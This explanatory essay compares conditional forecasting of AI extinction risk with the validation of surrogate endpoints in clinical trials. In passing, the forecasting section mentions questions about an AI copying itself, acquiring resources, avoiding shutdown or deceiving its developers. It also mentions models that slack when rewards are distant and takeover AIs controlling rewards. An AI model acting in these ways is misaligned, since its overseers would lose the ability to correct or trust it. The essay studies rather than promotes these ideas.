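The strongest crux for both sceptics and concerned participants was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps but said a demonstration would shift their views. Concerned participants said that several more years of progress without such a finding would reassure them. The two groups' other cruxes overlapped little. Concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while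 sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems doing harm in pursuit of power. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI abilities were weak cruxes for both groups.

At least half of each group had some question worth 5% to 10% of the maximum VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this size with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% who gave an event the same chance would have to move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. These shifts are considerable for an individual but do little to reduce the disagreement between the groups. The METR question would shrink the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or about 5%.

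### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people:

VOD = D now − [P(c) × D after a yes + P(not c) × D after a no]

D measures the disagreement, most simply as the gap in percentage points between two people's forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues instead use the gain in logarithmic score that each person would expect from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. When the two people disagree about P(c), McCaslin and colleagues use the geometric mean of their odds. A negative VOD means the answer will probably increase the two people's disagreement.

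VOI and VOD can differ completely. In an invented example, a pessimist who puts the risk at 20% and an optimist who puts it at 0.5% consider the METR question. The pessimist gives a yes an 80% chance, and the optimist gives it 20%.

| | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.5% | 19.5 points |
| After a yes | 24% | 2% | 22 points |
| After a no | 4% | 0.125% | 3.9 points |

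The pessimist's odds of a yes are 4 and the optimist's are 0.25. The geometric mean of these odds is 1, which is a probability of 50%. The expected gap is then the average of 22 points after a yes and 3.9 points after a no, or 12.9 points, so the question would be expected to close a third of the disagreement. The entire expected reduction comes from the chance of a no, which would surprise the pessimist, since a yes widens the gap slightly.

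Now suppose the optimist also thinks a yes is 80% likely, and would move to 0.6% after a yes and 0.1% after a no. The pessimist's numbers haven't changed, so the question's value to her is still 5.2% of maximum VOI. But the expected gap between their forecasts is 0.8 × 23.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 = 19.5 points, the same as today.

A question can be expected to narrow a disagreement between two people only if they also disagree about what the answer will be. Each person's possible forecasts must average out to her present one, so if both use the same P(c), the gap between their forecasts must average out to the present gap. The expected gap is even larger if one of the answers would reverse which of them has the higher forecast. The same is true of the logarithmic version of VOD.

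The rule explains much about the collaboration's modest result. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the XPT often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. In the collaboration, both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. If forecasters have similar expectations for 2030, the events of that year can't be expected to settle their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute also argues that if a single question could have closed most of the gap, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

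### Do the scores describe the world?

The main objection to all these scores is that two of the three numbers behind them, P(U) and P(U | c), are estimates about extinction by 2100 that nobody has checked. Only P(c) is about something that will be settled soon. The survey software checked only that a forecaster's three numbers were arithmetically consistent, and consistent numbers can be wrong. So a high score shows that a forecaster believes an event is closely linked to extinction, but not that the link exists.

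Someone who believes that comets foretell disaster could put a 20% chance on a bright comet appearing by 2030 and say that its appearance would raise her probability of extinction from 3% to 9%. Her question would pass the consistency check and score 8.9% of maximum VOI, the same as the AI accident in the previous section.

The last step is the most open to dispute. The participants knew far more about AI than the comet-watcher knows about comets, and an informed person's belief is some evidence about the world. A doctor's hunch that a symptom is serious deserves attention even without a trial, but the doctor has seen what happened to earlier patients, while nobody has seen an AI warning sign followed by extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how accurate people's conditional forecasts are, even on easier subjects, and that most forecasting research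 covers events less than two years away.

The ratings also contradict one another in ways that informed beliefs should not. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why experts thought a warning shot (a limited harmful AI event taken as a sign of worse to come) would make extinction more likely, when it might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that few experts had rated the question, and that it concerned people losing control of their affairs, which may provoke less reaction than deaths. It added that in the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group would have lowered its estimate of the risk after a series of escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. The two groups of worried experts overlapped substantially. Whether experts think a warning shot raises or lowers the risk seems to depend on the question's wording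 and on which few people answered.

The scores are still useful to anyone who wants to change a sceptic's mind, because they show that a demonstration would do more than an essay. But a government that wants to know which events signal danger needs a real link between the events and the danger, and researchers have proposed several ways to make the conditional probabilities more trustworthy.

### Reciprocal scoring

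The XPT rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-run forecasts. Karger and colleagues propose extending this method, called reciprocal scoring, to every node of a conditional tree. They would divide proven forecasters into separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can lead them to agree on a lazy one. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing her answer alone. But if everyone believes that at least one of them will do the serious modelling, and that serious modelling leads to the same answer,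 500 million is the only sensible choice. The method therefore depends on forecasters with reputations for hard work.

Their formal model assumes that each forecaster receives some information centred on the truth. Call the true value T and her own error e. If the assumption fails because everybody shares a bias b, her view is T + b + e. The average view of a large group is T + b, since individual errors cancel. Her penalty depends on the difference:

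(T + b + e) − (T + b) = e

Neither the shared bias nor the true value affects the rewards, so forecasters who all overrate a warning sign by a factor of ten will earn as much as forecasters who all rate it correctly, if their individual errors are the same size.

A forecaster who notices the bias has a reason to bias her own report too. In the model, she reports a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say, and she gives the others more weight when the prize is larger. Suppose she believes 5%, expects everyone else to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about being right. Her best report is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%.

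Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They defend the method by citing experiments on short-run questions, in which people paid to predict each other were often as accurate as people paid to predict events. These experiments are good evidence that the method gets people to think, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because forecasters on short-run questions have seen many of them resolve and could correct their shared mistakes. Reciprocal scoring could still reduce carelessness, and the correlation of 0.03 between one rating and the next leaves plenty of room for improvement.

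### Truth serums

Truth serums are payment schemes that reward honest answers to questions nobody can check. The economist Drazen Prelec started this work in 2004, and Tereick adapts a version that Radanovic and Faltings proposed in 2014. Each forecaster gives the probability of a short-term event and the probability of the long-term event if the short-term one happens. The scheme scores the first forecast for accuracy once the outcome of the short-term event is known, and compares the second with those of two other forecasters picked at random.

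Suppose Maria forecasts a 20% chance of an AI accident and a 9% chance of extinction if the accident happens. Tom's forecasts are 25% and 8%, and Lena's are 60% and 30%. Maria's accident forecast is closer to Tom's than to Lena's, so the scheme penalizes her if her conditional forecast is closer to Lena's. Her 9% is closer to Tom's 8%, so she keeps her full score. If she had carelessly written 25%, she would have been closer to Lena's 30% and would have been penalized.

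The reasoning is that some deep fact, such as the physical limits on computing, affects the short-term event, the long-term event and what each forecaster knows. People who have learned the same things about that fact should therefore agree on both forecasts. Tereick adds that the scheme works only if forecasters know more about such facts than about incidental, temporary factors, such as office politics at an AI company.

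Now suppose everyone has read the same misleading book and underestimates the link to extinction tenfold. Maria's conditional forecast becomes 0.9%, Tom's 0.8% and Lena's 3%. Dividing all the forecasts by ten keeps the distances between them in the same order, so Tom is still closer to Maria than Lena is, and nobody's payment changes. However, the VOI of the question changes a great deal.

The accident forecast is scored against a real event, which is an advantage over reciprocal scoring. But the score measures skill at forecasting accidents, and it would be the same whether or not accidents foreshadow extinction.

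### Recursive forecasting

*Recursive forecasting* (Arun 2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a forecasting method for AI models that try hard only when a reward is coming soon. For an election in November, the user asks the model in August to predict its September answer, in September to predict its October answer, and in October to predict the result. The user scores each answer against the next, and the October answer against the result. If the model foresees that it will make a mistake in October, it should also foresee that it will then have a reason to avoid it, so its best strategy at every step is to forecast the election itself.

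The chain works because it ends in an event. Arun writes that without one, the model could predict anything as long as its later predictions agreed. Suppose one forecaster says every year until 2099 that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 10%, and another says 0.1%. Each forecaster's predictions agree perfectly from year to year, so both get the same score until the last year.

Some errors would show up sooner. A forecaster who likes to sound gloomy might add half a percentage point to whatever she expects to say next year. Over 20 yearly links, this adds up to ten points. But she also misses by half a point each year, and Arun expects training to correct this. The method can therefore catch a bias that is added at each step, but not a mistaken belief she holds throughout, because that belief produces no misses.

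Arun warns against using the method to forecast an AI takeover, because AI systems that had seized control would control the rewards, and a model might give the answers they would reward. One suggestion is to end the chain at an earlier measurable event, such as the first failures of the systems that keep AI under control. That would give good forecasts of the earlier event but leave its connection with takeover as uncertain as before.

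### What 2030 will settle

McCaslin and colleagues plan the most direct check, which is to ask the same people again for their probability of extinction when the 2030 questions resolve and see whether their answers have changed as they said they would.

The forecasts of the events themselves can be tested, because the outcomes will show whether experts or superforecasters were closer. Experts gave a 66% chance that, after a costly incident, developers or specialists would conclude that a leading laboratory's AI had behaved deceptively, while superforecasters gave 32%. For administrative disempowerment, the figures were 37% and 16%.

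The other part compares a person's forecast in 2030 with what she predicted in 2023 that it would be. The comet-watcher would pass by moving to 9% when the comet appears, but this would show only that she had predicted her own forecast correctly. A failure would be more informative, since it would mean that the VOI scores didn't describe even the forecasters' own beliefs.

It will be hard to tell whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would, because their estimates also drift for other reasons. Between July 2023 and early 2024, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, almost entirely because two of them raised theirs about fourfold, even though none of the rated questions had come due. That rise was larger than the average increase they had said they would make after a yes on any of the 2030 questions except administrative disempowerment.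 To separate the effect of an answer from this drift, researchers would need to ask for estimates just before and just after each question resolves.

### Where a shared bias might come from

The participants could plausibly all share a bias, since both studies drew on the same small group. The eight superforecasters who rated the interview questions had just spent two months in the adversarial collaboration, and the experts came from its list of candidates. Participants in the collaboration also said that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a respected colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence. But people who treat one another's opinions as evidence can spread errors as easily as discoveries.

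The experts' average probability of extinction is 67 times the superforecasters', so at least one group must be far from the best estimate, which suggests that its members share a large error. Yet a member of either group who was paid to predict her own colleagues' forecasts would do well, as the XPT's superforecasters did. Paying each group to predict the other's forecasts would measure the disagreement more exactly, but it wouldn't show which group is wrong.

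## When a surrogate endpoint is valid in medicine

In medicine, researchers can measure an early sign and the final outcome in the same patients, which forecasters of human extinction cannot do. Since the late 1980s, medical researchers have used such data to work out when an early measurement can replace the final outcome. They have found that a measurement may predict fairly well which patients will survive but not help them judge which drugs save lives.

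### Prentice's criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gave the first formal definition of a surrogate. A measurement is a surrogate if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. If the true outcome is death, for example, a drug must change the surrogate if and only if it changes deaths. The definition doesn't cover the size of the effect.

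To make this testable, write S for the surrogate, T for the outcome (say, survival) and Z for the treatment a patient received. The central criterion is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For a surrogate endpoint to be valid, knowing which treatment a patient had must not help predict her outcome once her surrogate result is known. The surrogate S must also predict the outcome T, so P(T | S) ≠ P(T). Prentice wrote both conditions in terms of death rates over time. The rate at which surviving patients die at time t may depend on the surrogate's history up to t but, given that history, not on the treatment.

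The criterion leads back to the definition because survival in each arm of a trial is an average over surrogate results:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

If the central criterion holds, Z disappears from the first factor on the right. Treatment can then affect survival only by changing how many patients have each surrogate result, so a treatment that doesn't change those numbers can't change survival. A treatment that does change them must also change survival, unless it moves some patients to safer results and others to more dangerous ones and the effects on survival cancel exactly. Prentice excludes that case and regards the exclusion as usually harmless.

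A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records might stand in for lung cancer when researchers compare educational programmes, but they would be useless for comparing pills meant to prevent the disease.

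### A drug that improves the surrogate and kills patients

An invented trial shows what can go wrong when the central criterion fails.

| | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good surrogate result | 50% | 80% |
| Survival among patients with a good result | 90% | 80% |
| Survival among patients with a bad result | 70% | 60% |
| Survival among all patients | 80% | 76% |

The drug gives many more patients a good result on the surrogate endpoint. In both arms of the trial, patients with a good result are 20 percentage points more likely to survive than those with a bad one. But the drug kills four patients in every hundred.

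At the control arm's survival rates, 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 70% = 86% of treated patients would have survived, six points more than in the control arm, because more of them had good surrogate results. But at each surrogate result, treated patients' survival is ten points lower than control patients', perhaps because the drug damages the heart in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. The drug therefore lowers overall survival by four points even though it improves the surrogate, a pattern statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

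One proposed fix for Prentice's criterion was to measure how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for, instead of requiring it to account for the whole effect. To calculate this "proportion explained", divide the treatment's effect among patients with the same surrogate result by its total effect, and subtract the answer from one. In the invented trial it is 1 − (−10)/(−4), or −150%, but a proportion can't be negative. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, add that the estimate is very imprecise unless the treatment's effect on the outcome is more than four times its standard error. Few trials find such a clear effect, and a surrogate is less needed in those that do.

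### Why nobody can verify the central criterion

Prentice's criteria require that treatment have no remaining effect on the true endpoint once the surrogate is known. A statistical test can detect such an effect, but failing to detect one doesn't show that there is none. MacCormick and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the criteria to reject bad surrogates but never to validate good ones.

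Researchers sometimes treat a failure to detect a remaining treatment effect as evidence that there is none. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* tested whether treatment in a throat cancer trial still affected five-year survival after accounting for whether the disease had come back or the patient had died within two or three years. Every p-value was above 0.10, and the researchers concluded that the surrogates satisfied the criterion.

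The invented drug could pass the same test. Suppose the trial had 100 patients in each arm. Among patients with a good result on the surrogate, 45 of 50 control patients and 64 of 80 treated patients survive (p = 0.13). Among those with a bad result, 35 of 50 control patients and 12 of 20 treated patients survive (p = 0.42). The number of patients with a good result rises from 50 to 80, far more than chance would plausibly explain. A company could truthfully report that the drug improves the surrogate, that the surrogate predicts survival, and that tests found no statistically significant separate effect on survival. Only a much larger trial would reveal the harm, and avoiding large trials is the main reason for using a surrogate.

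The criterion is also so demanding that few measurements could meet it. Prentice considers whether researchers could compare breast cancer screening programmes by counting "advanced" cancers instead of deaths. Screened and unscreened women would need to have the same risk of dying from breast cancer, both among those without an advanced cancer and among those with one. The first condition requires a definition of "advanced" that includes nearly every dangerous tumour. The second favours a narrow definition, because a broad one would include tumours that screening catches early enough to cure. A definition that meets both conditions may not exist.

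Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but not the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring its full benefit, and may never make up for the earlier exposure.

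### Individual-level and trial-level association

Later statisticians began to measure how good a surrogate is instead of asking whether it is perfect. They measure the individual-level association, which is the link between surrogate and outcome among patients, and the trial-level association, which is the link across many trials between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome.

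Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a model that yields both. For measurements such as blood pressure, it has one equation for the surrogate and one for the outcome of patient i in trial j:

S_ij = μ_j + α_j Z_ij + e_ij

T_ij = ν_j + β_j Z_ij + f_ij

Here Z is 1 for patients who received the new treatment and 0 for the others. The treatment's effect in trial j is α_j on the surrogate and β_j on the outcome. The terms e and f are the amounts by which a patient differs from the average of her arm.

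The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between e and f across all patients. It shows whether patients whose surrogate result is unusually good compared with others on the same treatment also tend to have unusually good outcomes. One large group of patients is enough to estimate it.

To calculate the trial-level R², researchers plot each trial as one point, with α_j on the horizontal axis and β_j on the vertical. They fit a line through the points, usually giving larger trials more weight, and R² is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. This requires many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, or one very large trial that can be split by country or hospital. The invented drug would be a point at +30 for the surrogate and −4 for survival, and a few points like it would make the line fit poorly.

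*Evaluation of Event-Free Survival Surrogating Overall Survival as the Endpoint* offers an example of a strong trial-level link in cancers of the stomach and gullet. Researchers combined trials with 2,837 patients and used hazard ratios, which divide the rate of events in one group by the rate in another, so that a value below 1 favours the new treatment. The surrogate was survival without the cancer progressing or returning. The fitted line was

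ln(hazard ratio for death) = 0.76 × ln(hazard ratio for the surrogate) − 0.007

with an R² of 0.83. If a new drug of the same kind cut the rate of surrogate events by 30%, the line would predict a hazard ratio for death of 0.76, or about 24% fewer deaths per unit of time.

### The breast cancer case

Pathological complete response in breast cancer is a well-known example of a surrogate that predicts survival for individual patients but does not reliably predict a treatment's effect on survival across trials. Some patients receive drugs to shrink the tumour before surgery. They have had a pathological complete response if the pathologist then finds no invasive cancer in the breast tissue and lymph nodes. Doctors know this result within months, while deaths take years to accumulate.

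*Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) pooled records of 11,955 patients from 12 international trials, in a project that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up. About 18% of the patients had a complete response. Compared with the other patients, their hazard ratio was 0.36 for death and 0.48 for death or a return or worsening of the cancer. The link was strongest in aggressive cancers. Among patients with triple-negative tumours, which lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target, the hazard ratio for death was 0.16.

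Cortazar and colleagues then used ten randomised comparisons with 9,440 patients to examine whether treatments that produced more complete responses also produced better survival. The trial-level R² was 0.24 for survival (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.70) and 0.03 for survival without the cancer returning or worsening (0.00 to 0.25). So although a woman whose tumour disappeared had good reason for optimism, evidence that a drug made more tumours disappear did not establish that it saved more lives.

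The design of the trials may be part of the reason. Most of them mixed different types of tumour and compared similar chemotherapies, whose response rates usually differed by only 1 to 11 percentage points. Suppose a complete response raised a patient's chance of living five years from 80% to 92%. A drug that produced five more complete responses per hundred patients would then add 0.6 points to survival, and a trial would need more than 60,000 patients in each arm to detect that reliably. Response rates differed greatly in only one trial, which compared chemotherapy with and without the targeted drug trastuzumab. Complete responses rose by 20 points with trastuzumab, and the share of patients alive and free of recurrence or progression after five years rose by 13, although the treated patients also received the drug after surgery. Cortazar and colleagues therefore still expect a drug with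 a very large effect on complete responses to improve survival.

Later evidence has not validated complete response as a surrogate for survival. *Breast Cancer Patient's Outcomes after Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy and Surgery* cites a subsequent meta-analysis that again found only a weak link between a treatment's effect on complete response and its effect on survival. *Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* reports no trial-level correlation between the two. The FDA lets companies use complete response to get early, provisional approval of a breast cancer drug, but wants evidence on long-term outcomes before it grants full approval.

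Researchers still confuse the two associations. *Pathological complete response as a surrogate to improved survival* (Davey, Browne and colleagues, 2022) combined 78 studies of 25,150 patients with one type of breast cancer. It showed that patients with a complete response live longer, and concluded that complete response may be an appropriate endpoint for clinical research. But it compared patients with one another and did not test whether treatments that produce more complete responses also lengthen lives.

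### Why the two associations come apart

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad et al., 2022) gives three reasons why a surrogate can predict patients' outcomes without predicting the effects of treatments. One is that the treatment may affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as in the invented trial. Another is that doctors may react to the surrogate. If they give extra chemotherapy to women whose tumours did not disappear, and it works, those women will live as long as the women whose tumours did, and a drug that made more tumours disappear will seem to have no survival advantage.

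The remaining reason is confounding, in which another factor affects both the surrogate and survival. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 patients are robust, with a 90% chance of surviving, and 50 are frail, with a 70% chance. Without the drug, all the robust patients and none of the frail ones have a good surrogate result. The drug gives 30 of the frail patients a good result too, without improving their survival. In the treated arm, the 80 patients with a good result have an 82.5% chance of surviving and the 20 with a bad result have a 70% chance, so the surrogate still predicts survival, but overall survival is 80% with or without the drug. Researchers can adjust for frailty if they have measured it, but not for factors they don't know about.

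In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a different approach, principal stratification, which compares what would have happened to the same patient under each treatment. They group patients by the surrogate results they would have with and without the drug. By their definition, a surrogate is valid if the drug doesn't affect survival among patients whose surrogate result it doesn't change. Weir and Taylor explain that a good surrogate must also predict outcomes well in future trials that measure only the surrogate.

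This is hard to check because no patient is ever seen under both treatments. In the invented trial with the harmful drug, assume that the drug never makes anyone's surrogate result worse. Then 50% of patients would have a good result either way, 30% would have one only with the drug, and 20% would have a bad result either way. The trial's figures fit a drug that lowers survival from 77% to 63% among the 30% and affects nobody else, which would make the surrogate valid in this sense. They fit equally well if the drug lowers survival by four percentage points in all three groups, which would make the surrogate invalid. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, finds the idea elegant but says that it hasn't yet led to convincing applications, largely because these unobserved probabilities are hard to estimate.

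### How strong the link must be

The surrogate threshold effect is more practical for a regulator judging a new drug than a trial-level R², which isn't enough on its own to reach a conclusion. Buyse defines the surrogate threshold effect as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the outcome.

Suppose that 95% of new trials would fall within 0.25 of the line for stomach and gullet cancers on the logarithmic scale (an invented figure). A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 for the surrogate would then have a predicted hazard ratio for death between 0.65 and 1.08, so it might have no effect on survival or even shorten it. The upper end of the range falls below 1 only when the surrogate's hazard ratio is below about 0.73, which is the threshold. A weaker trial-level link widens the range and lowers the threshold, sometimes to a value that no real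 drug could reach. Kemp and Prasad (2017) object in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* that researchers who don't know in advance which threshold to look for may try many until one fits by chance.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for the country's health system, sets numerical cut-offs. As Kemp and Prasad report them, a surrogate is proven valid if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation R is at least 0.85, and proven invalid if the upper end is 0.7 or less. Everything in between is unclear. In terms of R², the cut-offs are about 0.72 and 0.49. Applying them to the trial-level figures from Cortazar and colleagues and from Buyse and colleagues gives:

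| Surrogate and outcome | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Status under the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response, for survival without recurrence or progression (breast cancer) | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | Proven invalid |
| Complete response, for survival (breast cancer) | 0.24 (0.00–0.70) | Unclear |
| Survival without disease, for survival (HER2-positive breast cancer) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | Unclear |
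| Survival without progression, for survival (advanced colorectal cancer, older trials) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) | Proven valid |
| Survival without progression, for survival (advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) | Unclear |

Kemp and Prasad call the cut-offs arbitrary but useful. The cut-offs are strict, since Buyse and colleagues present the HER2-positive result, from eight trials with 21,480 patients, as a success. Weir and Taylor quote a stricter wording of IQWiG's rule, which rejects a surrogate when the lower end of the interval is at or below 0.7. Under that wording, complete response and the later colorectal result would also fail for overall survival.

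The colorectal rows also show that a surrogate can lose its validity over time. When the older trials ran, patients whose cancer progressed had only one family of drugs available. They had more options by the time of the later analysis, which covered 22 trials and 16,762 patients. Buyse and colleagues say that such treatments can weaken the link between the surrogate and the final outcome, because what happens to patients after progression depends less on the drug under test.

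Most health agencies don't set a numerical threshold for accepting a surrogate endpoint as valid. Weir and Taylor describe a ranking of evidence, with randomised trials at the top if they show that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. Next is observational evidence that patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes. Biological plausibility, a reasoned account of how the surrogate lies on the path to the disease, ranks lowest. Trials of another disease or another class of drug may not qualify for the top rank. Guidance from NICE, which advises the health service in England, says that an association among patients isn't sufficient on its own.

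On this ranking, the link between a proxy question and AI catastrophe has only the lowest grade of support, which is a plausible account of how the event in the question might lead to catastrophe.

### What value of information measures

Percent of maximum VOI, the score that McCaslin and colleagues used for proxy questions, has a close relative in this literature. Ariel Alonso and Geert Molenberghs proposed an individual-level measure, written R²_h, that works for any kind of outcome. Side by side, the two are

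R²_h = [EP(T) − EP(T | S)] / EP(T)

percent of maximum VOI = [H(U) − H(U | c)] / H(U)

where H(U | c) is the average entropy left after the answer. EP is entropy power, which grows exponentially with entropy and lets the formula handle measurements such as blood pressure as well as yes-or-no events. For bell-shaped measurements it equals the variance, so R²_h becomes the ordinary squared correlation. Both formulas give the share of uncertainty about the final outcome that the early result removes. For yes-or-no outcomes R²_h can't reach 1, so statisticians divide it by its largest possible value. The AI accident question from the earlier example, with its 8.9% of maximum VOI, then scores 10.0%.

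Even if a forecaster's beliefs were as reliable as patient data, VOI would measure only individual-level association. In the invented trial, the surrogate removes 6.5% of the uncertainty about who survives in the control arm, slightly more than the superforecasters expected from their highest-rated question, and 2.9% in the treated arm. Neither figure indicates that the drug kills people.

Individual-level association is enough to update a probability, but judging a policy by its effect on a proxy requires trial-level association.

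A safety law that would halve the chance of an accident, from 20% to 10%, might not lower the risk of extinction. The forecaster gives extinction a 9% probability after an accident and 1.5% without one. If the law meets Prentice's central criterion, meaning that it affects extinction only through accidents, it would lower the risk from 3% to 0.10 × 9% + 0.90 × 1.5% = 2.25%. But the law might prevent accidents only by keeping today's unreliable systems out of hospitals and power stations, which could leave the risk at 3%. Or it might drive the most dangerous research into secret laboratories and raise the risk to 4%. The accident question has the same VOI in all three cases, because the forecaster calculated it for a world without the law.

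She could instead estimate how the law would change each probability, as Karger and colleagues propose for their conditional trees. If she did this for 20 policies, a statistician could plot her estimated effects on accidents against those on extinction and calculate a trial-level R². That R² would describe only how she thinks policies work.

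## Drug cases in which surrogates misled, and how often surrogates are checked

Several times, doctors have widely prescribed a drug because it improved a surrogate, and a large trial has later shown that the drug did nothing for patients or killed some of them. In most of these cases, researchers can say roughly why the surrogate misled them. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, sort the reasons by how the surrogate relates to the disease. A drug may do harm that the surrogate doesn't reflect. The surrogate may accompany the disease without causing it, or it may track only one of the ways the disease does damage.

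### Harm that the surrogate doesn't measure

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart, and these patients are more likely than others to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. Fleming and Powers estimate that more than a quarter of a million Americans a year received encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs.

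The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), it enrolled 2,309 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They all took a drug first. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* explains that the researchers then randomly assigned only patients whose extra beats had fallen by 80% to 90%, so everyone in the comparison had already responded on the surrogate.

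The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide early, after an average of ten months. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the causes of death:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

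The drugs raised the death rate from 3.5% to 8.3%, or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal events, including fainting, further heart attacks and heart failure, were equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would have missed the harm. The investigators couldn't explain the deaths. Fleming and Powers suspect the drugs had effects that a count of extra heartbeats doesn't capture.

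*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result to people with heart conditions that the trial did not study.

Epoetin, a drug for anaemia, shows that a marker can mislead about a treatment even when it predicts patients' survival well. People with kidney failure often have too few red blood cells, and those with more live longer. In the Normal Hematocrit Trial, 1,233 patients received a standard or a high dose of epoetin. Across both groups, patients whose red cells made up 10 percentage points more of their blood had about a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised the red cell count, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly because it made blood clots more likely. The invented trial in the previous section showed the same pattern.

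A surrogate also misled in a trial of a drug for septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection. The drug brought more patients out of shock within 72 hours but raised mortality within weeks (cited in Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues, 2023, *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies*).

PI3K inhibitors caused harm more slowly. These drugs block an enzyme that some blood cancers depend on, and they shrink tumours in about half to three quarters of patients. *Targeting PI3Kδ in cancer* (Hao, Arnold and Kolesar, 2025) reviews the four that the FDA approved for these cancers.

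| Drug | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Idelalisib | Tumours shrank in 57% of 125 patients, with no comparison group | Deaths from toxicity more than doubled in a randomised trial |
| Copanlisib, with rituximab | 21.5 months before the cancer progressed, against 13.8 | No benefit in the interim analysis |
| Duvelisib | 13.3 months before the cancer progressed, against 9.9 | Hazard ratio for death 1.09 (95% interval 0.79–1.51) |
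| Umbralisib, with ublituximab | Hazard ratio for progression or death 0.55 | Hazard ratio for death 1.23 in the interim analysis |

The duvelisib result alone proves little, since its interval runs from a useful benefit to a serious harm. The pattern across trials is stronger evidence. *Development and safety of PI3K inhibitors in cancer* reports that FDA staff reviewed six randomised trials in April 2022 and found in each a delay or possible delay in progression, together with a trend towards worse survival. If the drugs made no difference to survival, and each trial was equally likely to show a trend in either direction, all six would show a trend towards worse survival about one time in 64.

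Hao and colleagues trace the harm to the drugs' intended action. Healthy immune cells also need the enzyme the drugs block, so patients became vulnerable to infections, and their immune systems attacked the gut, liver and lungs. Patients on the drugs did better at first but lost that advantage as serious side effects accumulated. In the duvelisib trial, the survival curves crossed only after about 45 months.

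The surrogate may also have made the drugs look more effective than they were, because a scan that shows a smaller lymph node doesn't show where the cancer cells went. Hao and colleagues link the high response rates to the drugs' ability to drive these cells out of the lymph nodes, and early in treatment the cells appeared in the blood.

### Markers that accompany a disease without causing it

Fleming and Powers explain this failure with CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Pregnant women with HIV who have low CD4 counts are more likely to infect their babies, because a large amount of virus in the blood both destroys CD4 cells and infects the child. A drug that raised the mother's CD4 count late in pregnancy but did not affect the virus would improve the marker without changing the baby's risk. The CD4 count would still help a doctor estimate that risk before treatment.

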